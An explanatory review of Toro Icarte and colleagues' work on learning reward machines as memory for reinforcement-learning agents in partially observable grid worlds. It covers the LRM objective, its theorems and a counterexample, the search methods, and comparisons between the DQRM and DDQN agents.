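# Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning (Toro Icarte and co-authors, NeurIPS 2019)

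## How can a reward machine serve as an agent's memory?

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that outputs rewards as events happen to a learning agent. It has a few internal states and fixed rules for moving between them. Researchers first wrote such machines by hand to specify an agent's task. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) also uses them as memory for an agent that sees only part of its world. The agent records its experience and searches for a small machine whose current state can stand in for what the agent saw earlier but cannot see now. On three small grid worlds, agents with a learned machine collected far more reward than agents whose memory was a recurrent neural network, the usual choice for such problems.

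Rodrigo Toro Icarte, Ethan Waldie, Toryn Klassen, Richard Valenzano, Margarita Castro and Sheila McIlraith published the full paper in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All were at the University of Toronto except Valenzano, who worked at the company Element AI. Earlier that year, Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues had presented the core of the method in a short paper, *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, at RLDM, a smaller conference.

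Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021) released an extended version, *Learning Reward Machines*, as a preprint in December 2021. It kept the idea, the theorems and the three test worlds, and compared more ways of searching for the machine. A local search that restarts from random machines beat the tabu search of 2019, and the agents' results improved considerably. Figures from the two versions describe different runs, so they should not be mixed. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2023) then published the study in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, also under the title *Learning Reward Machines*. The preprint and journal abstracts match except for a reworded opening definition of reinforcement learning, and both include the claim to outperform three recurrent baselines on three domains.

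### States, observations and the Markov property

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a new state s′ and returns a number, the reward r. At first the agent doesn't know how states change or how rewards are determined. It learns a policy, written π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in each state. The best policy has the largest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in the experiments of both the 2019 paper and the preprint, so a reward ten steps ahead is multiplied by about 0.35.

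Q-learning is a standard way to find such a policy. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and corrects that estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Once the estimates are right, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) note in *Reward Machines* that the method converges to an optimal policy provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that it is "off-policy", meaning that it can learn from steps that some other policy chose. For worlds too large for a table, a neural network replaces the table of Q-values. Learned reward machines are used with double deep Q-learning (DDQN), in which one network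 picks the next action and a second estimates its value, to reduce overestimation.

All this depends on the Markov property, which means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, regardless of the earlier history. A problem with this property is a Markov decision process, ⟨S, A, r, p, γ⟩, with states S, actions A, reward function r, transition probabilities p and discount factor γ.

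A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set of observations O and a function ω to a Markov decision process, where ω(o|s) is the probability of observing o in state s. The agent receives o but never s. The hidden states still have the Markov property, but the observations often lack it because two different states can produce the same observation.

### The cookie domain

The running example in both papers is a small grid world in which a hallway connects three rooms (the colours here are the preprint's). There is no cookie until the agent presses a button in the orange room, which makes one appear at random in either the green room or the blue room. The agent eats the cookie by reaching it, which earns a reward of 1, and can then go back and press the button again. If it presses the button while a cookie is still there, that cookie disappears and a new one appears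 at random in one of the two rooms. An episode lasts 5,000 steps, in which the agent should eat as many cookies as it can, and 5% of its moves go wrong.

The agent sees only the room it occupies, so the same observation on a hallway square can require different actions. If the agent has just eaten a cookie, it should head for the orange room. If it has pressed the button and then found the blue room empty, it should head for the green one. A policy that uses only the current observation must give the same action probabilities in both cases, so it can either always turn the same way or randomise and sometimes reach a cookie by chance. Q-learning has the same problem. Its single value for stepping towards the green room from that square is updated both in rounds where a cookie is in the green room and in rounds where no cookie exists, so it settles on a mix that is wrong for both.

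In principle the agent could choose its actions by the entire history of observations and actions, but that history grows with every step. If the rules of the world are known, there is an exact summary of it, the belief state: a probability b(s) for every hidden state s, given everything so far. After action a and observation o the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o|s′) · Σ p(s′|s, a) · b(s)

with the sum over all old states s. Take the moment after the button press, and suppose the two rooms are equally likely, so that the belief is one half for green and one half for blue. The agent walks into the blue room and finds it empty. That observation has probability 0 if the cookie is in blue and 1 if it is in green. Multiplying and rescaling gives 0 for blue and 1 for green, and the agent can walk straight to the green room. A policy that is optimal over belief states is optimal for the POMDP.

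A reinforcement-learning agent can't compute this update because it doesn't know p or ω. But in this domain, the belief about the cookie takes only four values: there is no cookie, it is in one of the two rooms but the agent doesn't know which, it is certainly in the green room, or it is certainly in the blue room. An agent that could switch correctly among four symbols would not need the probabilities.

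### Labels and machine states

A reward machine does this switching. It takes its input from a labelling function L rather than from raw observations, which might be images. Given one step of experience (an observation, an action and the next observation), L returns a label, which is the set of high-level facts that are now true. The cookie domain has seven possible facts. Four identify the room the agent is in, counting the hallway as a room. The other three are that a cookie is in the same room, that the agent has just pressed the button, and that it has just eaten a cookie. Seven facts could form 128 labels, but the domain's layout allows only nine.

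Formally, a reward machine is a tuple ⟨U, u0, δu, δr⟩:

- U is a finite set of machine states, and u0 is the one in which every episode starts.
- δu takes a machine state and a label and returns the next machine state.
- δr takes a machine state and a label and returns a reward, a plain number.

The machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues single out for the cookie domain has four states, which match the four beliefs. Any label not in the table leaves the state unchanged.

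| Machine state | What it records | Labels that change it | Best destination from the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0 | no cookie anywhere | button pressed: to u1 | orange room |
| u1 | a cookie in green or blue | cookie seen in green, or blue found empty: to u2; cookie seen in blue, or green found empty: to u3 | green or blue, to look |
| u2 | cookie in green | cookie eaten: to u0, reward 1; button pressed: to u1 | green room |
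| u3 | cookie in blue | cookie eaten: to u0, reward 1; button pressed: to u1 | blue room |

In symbols, δu(u2, {green, eaten}) = u0 and δr(u2, {green, eaten}) = 1.

In one round, adapted from a trace in the preprint, the agent starts in the hallway with the machine in u0, enters the orange room and presses the button, which moves the machine to u1. It returns to the hallway, looks into the blue room and finds nothing there. The machine moves to u2 even though the agent hasn't seen the cookie, because the empty blue room is enough evidence that the cookie is in the green room. The agent crosses the hallway again, finds the cookie in the green room and eats it, and the machine returns to u0. The agent was in the hallway three times, with the machine in u0, then u1, then u2, and the right destination was different each time. A policy π(a|o, u) can distinguish these visits because it depends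 on both the observation and the machine state.

The agent also needs no memory beyond the current machine state, which is one of four and so takes two bits to store. The agent can see everything relevant to its next step inside its current room, but not what it will find in another room. The machine state captures everything the agent's history reveals about that. In u0 both rooms will be empty, and in u2 the cookie will be in the green room. In u1 the cookie's location is uncertain, but even a perfect record of the agent's history wouldn't help, because nothing in it indicates where the new cookie fell. The observation and machine state together therefore have the Markov property, which the observation alone lacks, so ordinary Q-learning can treat the pair as the state.

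Someone still has to supply the labelling function, and the machine can only track what the labels distinguish. If they left out the fact "a cookie is in this room", an empty green room would get the same label as a green room with a cookie in it, and seeing the room could no longer move the machine out of u1. A machine can also give the right rewards without being useful as memory. For example, a machine with a single state can give a reward of 1 for each cookie eaten, but it stores no information about the past. The agent therefore needs to judge machines by something other than whether they reproduce the rewards.

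### From written machines to learned ones

Reward machines began as a way to specify tasks. In *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) observed that somebody has to program the reward function anyway, but agents usually get it as a black box they can query but not inspect. If the programmer writes the reward as a machine and shows it to the agent, the agent can see the task's stages.

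Their example is an office laid out as a grid, where the agent should fetch coffee and bring it to a marked office without stepping on any of the decorations. The machine starts in u0, moves to u1 when the agent reaches the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the agent then reaches the office. Stepping on a decoration sends the machine to a state from which no reward can follow. The agent sees the full state of the environment, and the result of each move doesn't depend on history. It still needs the machine, because reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent has been to the coffee first.

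In the 2018 definition, the labelling function read the environment's full state, and δr returned a reward function for each move between machine states. In the learned machines, the labelling function reads observations and δr returns a number. The 2020 article calls machines that return numbers "simple" reward machines. Both versions have finitely many states, so they can distinguish only the histories that regular expressions can, and they cannot keep an unbounded count of how often something has happened.

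At the end of their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues remarked that reward machines "act as a small amount of memory" and that this should help under partial observability. The 2019 paper follows up that remark and uses the reward machine for a different purpose. In the coffee task, the machine tracks progress through the task, and the person who wrote the task knew which events mattered. In the cookie task, it tracks a hidden part of the world, and the agent has to work out from its own recorded experience which past events bear on what it will see next. Toro Icarte makes the same distinction when summarising a doctoral thesis on the subject, between given machines, which serve to speed up learning, and learned machines, which serve as external memory.

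The 2018 paper also introduced Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), an algorithm that exploits the machine's structure. QRM keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. Suppose the agent moves from s to s′ by action a. For each machine state u, the algorithm looks up the state u′ the machine would have moved to and the reward r it would have given, then updates Q_u(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q_u′(s′, a′). For example, an agent that enters the office without coffee receives no reward. It would have received 1 for the same step if the machine had been in u1, and QRM updates that state's Q-function accordingly, so the agent learns how to deliver coffee before it has delivered any.

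QRM converges to an optimal policy when it stores Q-values in tables and the environment is fully observable. Toro Icarte and colleagues tested it on four tasks in the office grid, in 30 independent trials. QRM quickly learned an optimal policy for every task. Hierarchical methods, which split a task into separately learned skills, converged to worse policies, and plain Q-learning did not find an optimal policy within the allotted training steps. A deep version, DQRM, replaces the tables with double deep Q-learning and is no longer guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy.

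Replaying a step under every machine state is sound when the agent sees the full state, because the chance of moving from s to s′ then does not depend on the machine's state. Under partial observability, the chance of the next observation can depend on it. For example, the agent can walk into the green room and see a cookie when the cookie machine is in u1 or u2, but never when it is in u0 or u3. Using that step to update Q_u0 would bias the estimate towards an event that cannot occur in u0, and the 2018 convergence proof does not cover such a case.

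## Which machine makes a good memory, and does the optimisation problem find it?

An agent that searches for a machine to use as memory needs a rule for comparing machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues took three candidate rules from earlier research, and each selects a different machine for the cookie domain.

### Three ways to rank machines

Researchers who learn finite-state machines from data usually look for the smallest machine that reproduces the recorded outputs. When the outputs are the cookie domain's rewards, that machine has only one state, so it is useless as memory.

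The same rule works well when the agent can see the full state. In the coffee task, only the reward depends on the past, so a machine that accounts for the rewards contains all the memory the agent lacks. Zhe Xu and co-authors, who posted their method online while the NeurIPS paper was under review, looked for the smallest machine that fits the rewards in fully observable problems. Toro Icarte and colleagues agree that this approach makes sense for such problems. By 2021 they could cite eight papers that shared its aim and its restriction to full observability.

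Under partial observability, the smallest machine may have some memory but not enough to predict the next observation. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describe an agent that must pick up a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa in another room. The agent sees only which area it is in. It earns its reward by sitting on the sofa after reaching the toilet, so the smallest machine that fits the rewards has two states, one for before the toilet and one for after. Neither state records whether the agent has the key, which determines whether moving up from the corridor takes it into the locked room or leaves it where it is. Wu and colleagues therefore learn a second automaton, a transition machine, to predict observations.

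Another rule ranks machines by how much reward the agent can earn with them. In the cookie domain, a machine with three states is enough. In u0 the agent goes to press the button, in u1 it looks in the blue room and eats the cookie if there is one, and in u2 it goes to the green room. The machine has no state for when the cookie is certainly in the blue room, and the agent doesn't need one because it always looks there first.

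This is the most direct measure of a good memory, but it takes a lot of computation because the agent has to learn a good policy for each machine being compared. With three states and nine labels, there are already 3^27 (about 7.6 trillion) ways to fill in the transition table. Toro Icarte and colleagues judged the amount of computation prohibitive and left the problem for future work.

The paper adopts a rule that favours the machine that best predicts what the agent will observe next, and this rule selects the four-state machine. Anyone can check a machine's predictions against recorded traces without training a policy.

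The idea comes from predictive state representations, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed in 2002. They define a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as walking into the green room and seeing a cookie. The aim is to find a few core tests whose probabilities, given any history, determine the probability of every other test. The core tests' probabilities can then serve as the agent's state.

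In the cookie domain, the two most useful tests are entering the green room and seeing a cookie, and entering the blue room and seeing a cookie. If no moves go wrong, their probabilities are (0, 0) before the button press, (½, ½) just after it, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) once the agent knows where the cookie is. These four pairs correspond to u0, u1, u2 and u3. A predictive state representation stores the probabilities, while a reward machine stores only which of the four cases applies. In a paper from the same months, Amy Zhang and co-authors learned a discrete representation of this kind directly from raw observations. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw "clear synergies" between that work and their own method.

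### Perfect machines

Let h be everything the agent has observed and done so far, ending in the current observation o. Let u be the state the machine has reached by reading the labels along the way. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect for a POMDP, with respect to a given labelling function, if

Pr(o′, r | h, a) = Pr(o′, r | o, u, a)

for every history h that any policy can produce and every action a. In words, once the agent knows the current observation and the machine state, the rest of its history can't improve its prediction of the next observation and reward. The definition places no condition on δr, the rewards that the machine itself outputs. Only the way the machine changes state matters.

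The four-state cookie machine passes this test, but the three-state machine fails it. If the agent presses the button, looks in the green room first and finds it empty, its history shows that the cookie must be in the blue room. But the three-state machine is still in u1, which also covers moments when the chance that the cookie is there is one half. The three-state machine nevertheless supports an optimal policy, so a perfect machine can store more than the agent needs to act optimally.

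A perfect machine is still worth aiming for, because any policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and machine state is then optimal for the whole POMDP. The pair and the action give the right probabilities for the next observation and reward. The next observation determines the next label, which determines the next machine state. The pair therefore behaves like the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. Two histories that end in the same pair give the same probabilities of future observations and rewards under any future plan, so the agent gains nothing by telling them apart. "Optimal" here refers to the rewards from the environment, whatever δr is.

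Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. The proof constructs a machine with one state for each reachable belief and a separate symbol for every pair of action and observation. Each label then contains everything the belief update needs, so δu can move from the state for the old belief to the state for the new one. The current belief fixes the probabilities of what comes next, as the definition requires. A machine built this way for the cookie domain would be much larger than the four-state one, because a belief covers the agent's position as well as the cookie's, while the four-state machine can get the agent's position from the observation.

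The condition on beliefs excludes many problems with noisy observations. Suppose the agent could never look into the rooms and had only a sensor that points to the correct room four times out of five. Starting from even odds, one reading for green raises the probability of green to 0.8, a second to about 0.94 and a third to about 0.98. Further readings for green keep raising it but never bring it to 1. Each value gives a different forecast for the next reading, so a machine with finitely many states cannot represent them all.

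The 2019 theorem guarantees a perfect machine "with respect to some labelling function". The preprint's version omits that phrase, but its proof still uses a symbol for every action and observation. This leaves a more practical gap, because neither version shows that the detectors someone actually supplies are good enough. Without the detector for a cookie in the room, for example, the cookie domain would still have finitely many beliefs, but no machine could be perfect.

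### The LRM problem

The most direct way to find a perfect machine would be to fit a model of Pr(o′, r | o, u, a) for each candidate and keep the candidate whose model predicts best. That is costly when observations are images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead ask only that the machine predict which labels can come next. This is the purpose of the prediction set N(u, label), which contains every label that appears in the traces immediately after the machine was in state u and read that label. The LRM problem is to choose the machine that minimises

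Σ log |N(u, label)|

where the sum runs over every step of every trace, |N| is the number of labels in the set, and the machine has at most u_max states.

The logarithm comes from treating the machine as a model that gives every label in a prediction set the same probability. If the set has k labels, the label that came next has probability 1/k, and the negative logarithm of that is log k. The sum is therefore the negative log-likelihood of the recorded labels, and the best machine is the one that makes them most likely. Without the limit u_max on the number of states, a machine could have a state for almost every recorded history and memorise the traces.

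In the hallway example, we count only changes of label, so another step along the hallway does not count as a new label. From the hallway, the agent can reach five labels: the orange room, the green room with or without a cookie, and the blue room with or without a cookie. A one-state machine has a single prediction set for the hallway, and with enough data all five labels end up in it, so every hallway visit adds log 5 ≈ 1.61 to the objective.

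The four-state machine has a separate set of possible next labels for each state. In u0 there is no cookie, so the next label is orange, empty green or empty blue. In u2 it is orange, green with a cookie or empty blue, and u3 is the same with green and blue swapped. Each of these sets has three labels and a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10. All five labels are possible only in u1, where the cookie could be in either room.

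In a round where the agent presses the button, finds the blue room empty and then eats the cookie in the green room, it visits the hallway in u0, u1 and u2. These three visits add 1.10 + 1.61 + 1.10 = 3.81 to the objective with the four-state machine and 3 × 1.61 = 4.83 with the one-state machine. Guessing uniformly among the possible next labels would get all three right one time in 45 (3 × 5 × 3) with the four-state machine and one time in 125 (5 × 5 × 5) with the one-state machine. Inside the rooms, the possible next labels do not depend on the machine's state, so the whole difference comes from the hallway.

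On this round the three-state machine does as well as the four-state one. The two differ when the agent searches the green room first and finds it empty, because the three-state machine then stays in u1 and adds another log 5 to its total on the next hallway visit.

| Machine | Hallway cost, blue room empty and searched first | Hallway cost, green room empty and searched first |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 4.83 | 4.83 |
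| Three states | 3.81 | 4.32 |
| Four states | 3.81 | 3.81 |

The agent that produces the traces moves at random at first, so it searches in both orders. Over many rounds, the four-state machine has the lowest objective value, as the prediction rule is meant to ensure.

The objective leaves out much of what the definition of a perfect machine includes: how often each label occurs, which action the agent took, what the raw observation shows beyond its label, and rewards. Because rewards are left out, the search does not determine δr. Toro Icarte and colleagues set it afterwards to the average reward in the traces for each machine state and label.

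### A perfect machine can lose

A third theorem is meant to connect the objective to perfect machines. According to the theorem, any perfect machine with at most u_max states is an optimal solution to the LRM problem when the number and length of the traces tend to infinity and the agent collecting them takes every action with at least some fixed probability, whatever it observes. The proof has two steps. With unlimited data, a prediction set contains exactly the labels that have a non-zero chance of coming next. A perfect machine predicts the next observation perfectly from o, u and a, so its prediction sets must be as small as possible.

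In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), Reviewer 3 doubted the second step. The reviewer could not follow the last sentence of the proof and suspected "some discrepancy" between the definition of a perfect machine and the objective. All the reviewers recommended acceptance, according to the NeurIPS meta-review. The preprint repeats the argument almost word for word but labels it "Proof" instead of "Proof sketch".

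The reviewer's suspicion was correct, and a small example that appears in neither paper shows why. An agent plays repeated rounds of a coin-flip game. The labels in each round are "start", then "heads" or "tails", then "blank" twice, and finally "gold" if the coin came up heads or "coal" if it came up tails. The raw observation contains more information than the label, since it includes the agent's position in the round and, once the coin has landed, which side is up.

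A one-state machine is perfect for this game because the observation already contains everything relevant to the next step. But the objective uses labels, and "blank" can come before "blank", "gold" or "coal", so each blank adds log 3 to the one-state machine's objective value. With a two-state machine that records the coin's result, each blank adds only log 2, because after heads a blank can lead only to another blank or to gold. Both machines also add log 2 at the start of the round, where the coin is still unknown. The totals per round are 2.89 for the one-state machine and 2.08 for the two-state machine, so if u_max is at least 2, the one-state machine is perfect but not optimal. Dropping repeated labels doesn't help, because the single remaining blank still adds log 2 for the one-state machine and nothing for the two-state machine.

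The proof fails because a perfect machine's state need not record information that the observation already provides, while the prediction sets depend only on the label and the machine state. The theorem holds if the label contains all the information in the observation about which labels can follow. A perfect machine's prediction set then contains exactly the labels that can come next given the full history. Given unlimited data, every other machine's set must also include those labels, so no machine can achieve a lower objective value.

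The mistake is harmless in the coin game because the two-state machine is also perfect and only stores something the agent can already see. It could do harm when u_max is tight, because the search might use up its states on visible facts that the labels omit and have none left for the hidden ones.

The cookie domain meets the condition only when repeated labels don't count. Every hallway square has the same label, although an agent in the middle of the hallway can see that its next square is also hallway. If every step counted, a machine with spare states could lower its cost by using them to track that the agent has just left one room and can't yet be entering another. When only changes of label count, this advantage disappears because every hallway square can lead to the same next labels. The preprint's search results are consistent with this. In local search on training sets of a million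 steps, with repeats removed, raising the limit from five states to ten lowered the average cost only from 26,462.6 to 26,461.7.

### An imperfect machine can win

Even where the theorem holds, an optimal solution to the LRM problem need not be a perfect machine. Reviewer 1 asked when predicting only which observations are possible would be a poor substitute for predicting their probabilities, and the published paper gives an example.

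In this example, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the gravity domain, the agent earns a reward for eating a cookie, but a force it cannot see pulls it down. When it tries to move up, it will most likely move down instead. A button switches the force off, and a second press switches it back on. The best policy is to press the button once and then go to the cookie. The only detectors are for the button and the cookie. A perfect machine needs two states, one for when the force is on and one for when it is off, and it changes state at each press.

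The objective does not favour that machine. With the force on, the agent is unlikely to reach the cookie, but it still can. So after a step on which neither detector fires, the next step can bring the button, the cookie or neither, whether the force is on or off. Both of the perfect machine's states therefore have the same prediction sets, and a one-state machine has the same objective value. The traces do contain evidence of the difference, since a randomly moving agent would reach the cookie more often with the force off, but a prediction set records only whether a label occurred, not how often. If the search returns the one-state machine, the agent has no record of whether it has already switched the force off, and a second press would switch it back on.

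## How is the machine found, and how does the agent learn to act with it?

There are too many possible machines to score them all. The cookie domain has nine labels and the experiments allowed up to ten machine states, so a ten-state machine's transition table has 90 entries with ten possible values each. That makes 10^90 tables, and too many remain even after removing those that differ only in how they number the states. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore settle for a good machine that they can find quickly, and replace it if later experience contradicts it.

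### Shrinking the data

The agent first takes 200,000 random steps. The labelling function turns each recorded trace into a sequence of labels, and the search uses only these sequences, not the raw observations or actions. Rewards are used only afterwards, to define the machine's reward function δr.

Most of the labels are repeats, because an agent that wanders at random spends many steps in the hallway before it enters a room. In the preprint, Toro Icarte and colleagues delete consecutive repeats, which reduces the labels from a million random steps to about 49,000 in the cookie domain. About 38,000 remain in the 2-keys domain, where the agent has to open two locked doors to reach some coffee and can carry only one key at a time. About 26,000 remain in the symbol domain, where the agent reads an instruction in one room and then goes to the matching symbol in another.

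Repeated labels are deleted from the training traces, but the agent later runs the machine on every step, repeats included. A machine fitted to the shortened traces could change state each time it reads the hallway label. This problem would not show up in training, where that label never comes twice in a row, but in use the machine would change state with every step along the hallway. The search therefore requires that if a label moves the machine into state u, the same label must leave it in u. In symbols, if δu(u′, label) = u, then δu(u, label) = u.

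Toro Icarte and colleagues always keep the first label of a trace and start deleting repeats from the second, so a trace that opens with several hallway steps begins with two hallway labels. They do this because the machine is already in u0 when the first label arrives, and δu applies only from the second label onwards. The second hallway label can therefore change the machine's state, and deleting all the repeats would remove that update.

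Compression loses information when the number of repeats matters. Suppose a door opens only after the agent waits beside it for three steps. A wait of one step and a wait of three look the same in the shortened trace, so no machine fitted to it can predict when the door will open. The extra rule also excludes some good small machines. The two-state machine for the gravity domain switches back and forth on the same label, a button press, which the rule forbids. A machine that obeys the rule would need two more states, one for the moment of each press, and would work only if the agent always did something else between presses.

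The last preparation step merges traces that begin with the same labels into a prefix tree, which stores each shared opening once. This works because a reward machine is deterministic, so such traces take it through the same states until they diverge. For example, the traces (b), (a, b) and (a, c) give a tree with five nodes: the root, a, b, ab and ac. The solver then assigns a machine state to each node instead of to each step of each trace, and weights the node's term in the objective by the number of traces that pass through it. Merging can't save much in the cookie domain, where a million steps make up only 200 episodes. Each episode is still about 240 labels long after compression, and random behaviour soon makes the traces diverge.

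### Four ways to search

The preprint compares four solvers. One uses mixed integer programming, which describes a problem with linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each tree node and machine state, a 0-or-1 variable indicates whether the node has that state. Other variables represent the transitions and the contents of the prediction sets. If a node has state u and its child has state u′, a constraint forces δu to send u to u′ on the label between the two nodes. The logarithm in the objective is not linear, so the model includes a 0-or-1 variable for each possible size of a prediction set and multiplies it by the logarithm of that size.

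Constraint programming can handle logical conditions directly, so it needs far fewer variables. The only decisions are the entries of the transition table, which determine everything else. There are 45 entries for the cookie domain with five states.

Both methods are exact, so given enough time they find the best machine and prove that it is the best. They branch on one choice after another and discard branches that cannot contain the optimum. The number of branches grows exponentially with the number of variables, so on large problems the methods run out of time.

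Local search does not prove that the machine it finds is optimal. It starts from a random machine and computes the objective for each neighbour, a machine that differs from it in exactly one transition. It then moves to the neighbour with the lowest objective, and repeats this until no neighbour improves on the current machine. With ten states and nine labels, a machine has up to 810 neighbours (90 entries with nine alternatives each), and the program must run each one through the traces. This takes up most of the computing time, so shorter traces make the search much faster.

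The search can get stuck at a machine that is better than all its neighbours but far from the best. One remedy is to restart from another random machine and keep the best one found so far. Tabu search instead moves to the best neighbour, even if it is worse than the current machine. It keeps a list of recent machines (100 in the experiments) that it may not revisit, so it can't go straight back. In principle both methods eventually reach an optimum, because any random restart might land on one, but with 10^90 tables that guarantee has no practical value.

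In 2019 Toro Icarte and colleagues chose tabu search after trying integer programming, evolutionary algorithms and several other methods. For the preprint they compared the four solvers on 120 problems, which covered the three domains, training sets of 1,000 to 1,000,000 random steps, and limits of five and ten states. Each solver had ten minutes on 62 processor cores. The exact methods used leading commercial software. Local search and tabu search were simple Python programs, which ran five times on each problem because their results vary. The table shows how often each solver reached the lowest objective value on the 30 problems for each size of training set. A tie counts for every solver involved.

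| Random steps in training set | Integer programming | Constraint programming | Local search with restarts | Tabu search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 29 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 21 | 18 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 6 | 27 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 8 |
| All | 38 | 60 | 85 | 28 |

The exact methods do best on the smallest problems, and restarts do best on the large ones. The large problems matter more in practice because the agent starts with 200,000 steps. Tabu search did better than these counts suggest. Its average score over all the problems, where lower is better, was 7,325, only 1% above the 7,252 for restarts, while integer programming averaged 9,733.

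Some of these searches clearly stopped short of the optimum. A limit of ten states still allows any five-state machine, so raising the limit from five to ten can't increase the minimum objective value. But with a million steps in the cookie domain, tabu search's average objective value rose from 26,833 to 27,092 under the higher limit, presumably because it had a much larger space to cover in the same ten minutes.

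With restarts, the cost in the same test fell by less than 1, plausibly because four states are enough to record nearly everything worth remembering in the cookie domain. In the symbol domain, the higher limit lowered the cost by 9%, from 29,687.7 to 27,050.4. There are nine possible instructions in that domain, since each combines one of three symbols with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow. A machine needs one state for each instruction and a tenth for the time before the agent has read it. Remembering the instruction lets the machine predict what the agent will see if it goes back to the room where the instruction is shown. In the 2-keys domain, where a perfect machine that Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote by hand has seven states, the cost fell by 4%.

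In the 2019 experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues also compared the machines found by tabu search with handwritten perfect ones. Most of them scored at least as well as the handwritten machine on the search objective, using the same training data, and the researchers conclude that tabu search finds perfect machines in most runs. The comparison supports only the weaker claim that the search does well on its objective. In the gravity domain, for example, a one-state machine would also score at least as well as the perfect machine, even though it is useless.

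### Acting, and searching again

Once the agent has a machine, it starts learning a policy. At each step it takes the action with the highest estimated value (Q-value) for the current observation and machine state, but one time in ten it acts at random. The environment returns a reward and a new observation, the machine updates its state based on the new label, and the agent updates its Q-values.

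The agent also checks whether the new label belongs to the prediction set N(u, label) for the machine state and label it had before the step. If it doesn't, the new label never followed that state and label in the training traces, so the agent adds the current trace to its data and runs the search again. It adopts the new machine only if that machine has a lower value on the search objective than the old one. It then ends the episode and starts learning its policy from scratch, because the old Q-values refer to machine states that no longer exist.

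For example, suppose that in the first traces the agent never pressed the button when it already knew that the cookie was in the green room. These traces give no reason to include the move from u2 back to u1, so the search might return a machine that stays in u2 when the agent presses the button. Later the agent presses it in that situation, the new cookie lands in the blue room, and the agent walks in from the hallway and sees it. That label is not in the prediction set for u2 and the hallway, so adding the trace to the data increases the set from three labels to four. Every hallway visit in u2 then adds log 4 instead of log 3 to the sum that the search minimizes. A machine with the missing move avoids this increase.

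This check matters because random behaviour rarely gets far into a task such as opening two doors in turn, so as the policy improves, the agent reaches situations that the first traces didn't contain. The check detects labels that the machine wrongly excludes, but it doesn't detect prediction sets that are too wide. The one-state gravity machine allows every label that can occur, so the agent would never have a reason to replace it, however badly it performed.

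Starting the policy from scratch also discards what the agent has learned about walking between rooms, much of which would still be useful. Toro Icarte and colleagues list this as an open problem. They point to a simple method for carrying over some Q-values, which Xu and co-authors proposed for fully observable problems, but leave its use under partial observability to future work.

### Sharing experience between machine states

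A DDQN agent takes the machine state as an extra input to its network and learns only from the environment's rewards, so it doesn't need δr. DQRM needs δr because it replays steps under other machine states and takes the rewards for those states from the averages recorded there. With the four-state cookie machine, the average for eating a cookie in the green room in u2 is 1, the correct value. In the symbol domain, the agent gets 1 for reaching the right symbol and −1 for reaching a wrong one. If the machine's state doesn't retain the instruction, δr for reaching a symbol is an average of the two, which never matches the actual reward. A poor machine should therefore harm DQRM more than DDQN. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest this as one reason why DQRM was less stable when tabu search chose the machine.

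Even with the right rewards, replaying can bias Q_u towards events that cannot happen in u, such as finding a cookie in the green room while the machine is in u0. The 2019 paper therefore uses a step to update Q_u only if the step's new label is in the prediction set for u and the previous label. If the agent enters the green room and sees a cookie, that step updates Q_u1 and Q_u2 but not the other two.

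The filter removes impossible steps but doesn't correct how often the possible ones occur. Suppose the agent has walked from the hallway into the green room 100 times. It was in u1 for 10 of those steps and found a cookie on 5 of them. It was in u2 for 60 and found a cookie every time, and in u0 or u3 for 30 and never found one. Both outcomes are possible in u1, so all 100 steps pass the filter for Q_u1, and 65 of them show a cookie. The agent learns Q_u1 as if the chance of a cookie were 65%, when it is 50%. This probably does little harm, because in u1 the agent should look in one of the rooms anyway. In the gravity domain, the same flaw would be serious, because the filter would let steps taken with the force on count as evidence about moving with the force off.

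To examine the benefit of sharing experience across machine states, Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a DDQN agent and a DQRM agent on the 2-keys domain with the same handwritten machine and random seed. The DDQN agent spent a lot of time pushing against the second door without a key. They explain that DDQN uses one network for all seven machine states, so a reward for reaching the coffee raises its estimates for that room even when the doors are shut. DQRM has a separate network for each machine state, and a single step between two rooms can train all of them. After a million training steps, both agents could solve the task, DQRM in 83 steps and DDQN in 102. Because each agent was trained only once, the comparison illustrates the explanation more than it tests it.

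### Building a machine by merging states

The LRM approach generates whole candidate machines and scores them. An older way to learn a finite-state machine starts from the prefix tree of the traces and merges its nodes. Finding an exact solution from a fixed set of traces is NP-hard, as *PAC learning PDFA from data streams* (2026) notes, so no known method is fast in every case. State merging avoids a full search by making one merge at a time.

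Wu and colleagues use it to infer both their transition machine and their reward machine. Their algorithm begins with the root of the tree as the only confirmed state. It takes a node directly below a confirmed state and tries to merge it with each confirmed state in turn. A merge fails if the two nodes give different outputs for the same observation and action, or if merging them would also force a merge of two later nodes that do. If every merge fails, the node becomes a confirmed state. With rich enough traces, the algorithm provably returns the smallest correct machine.

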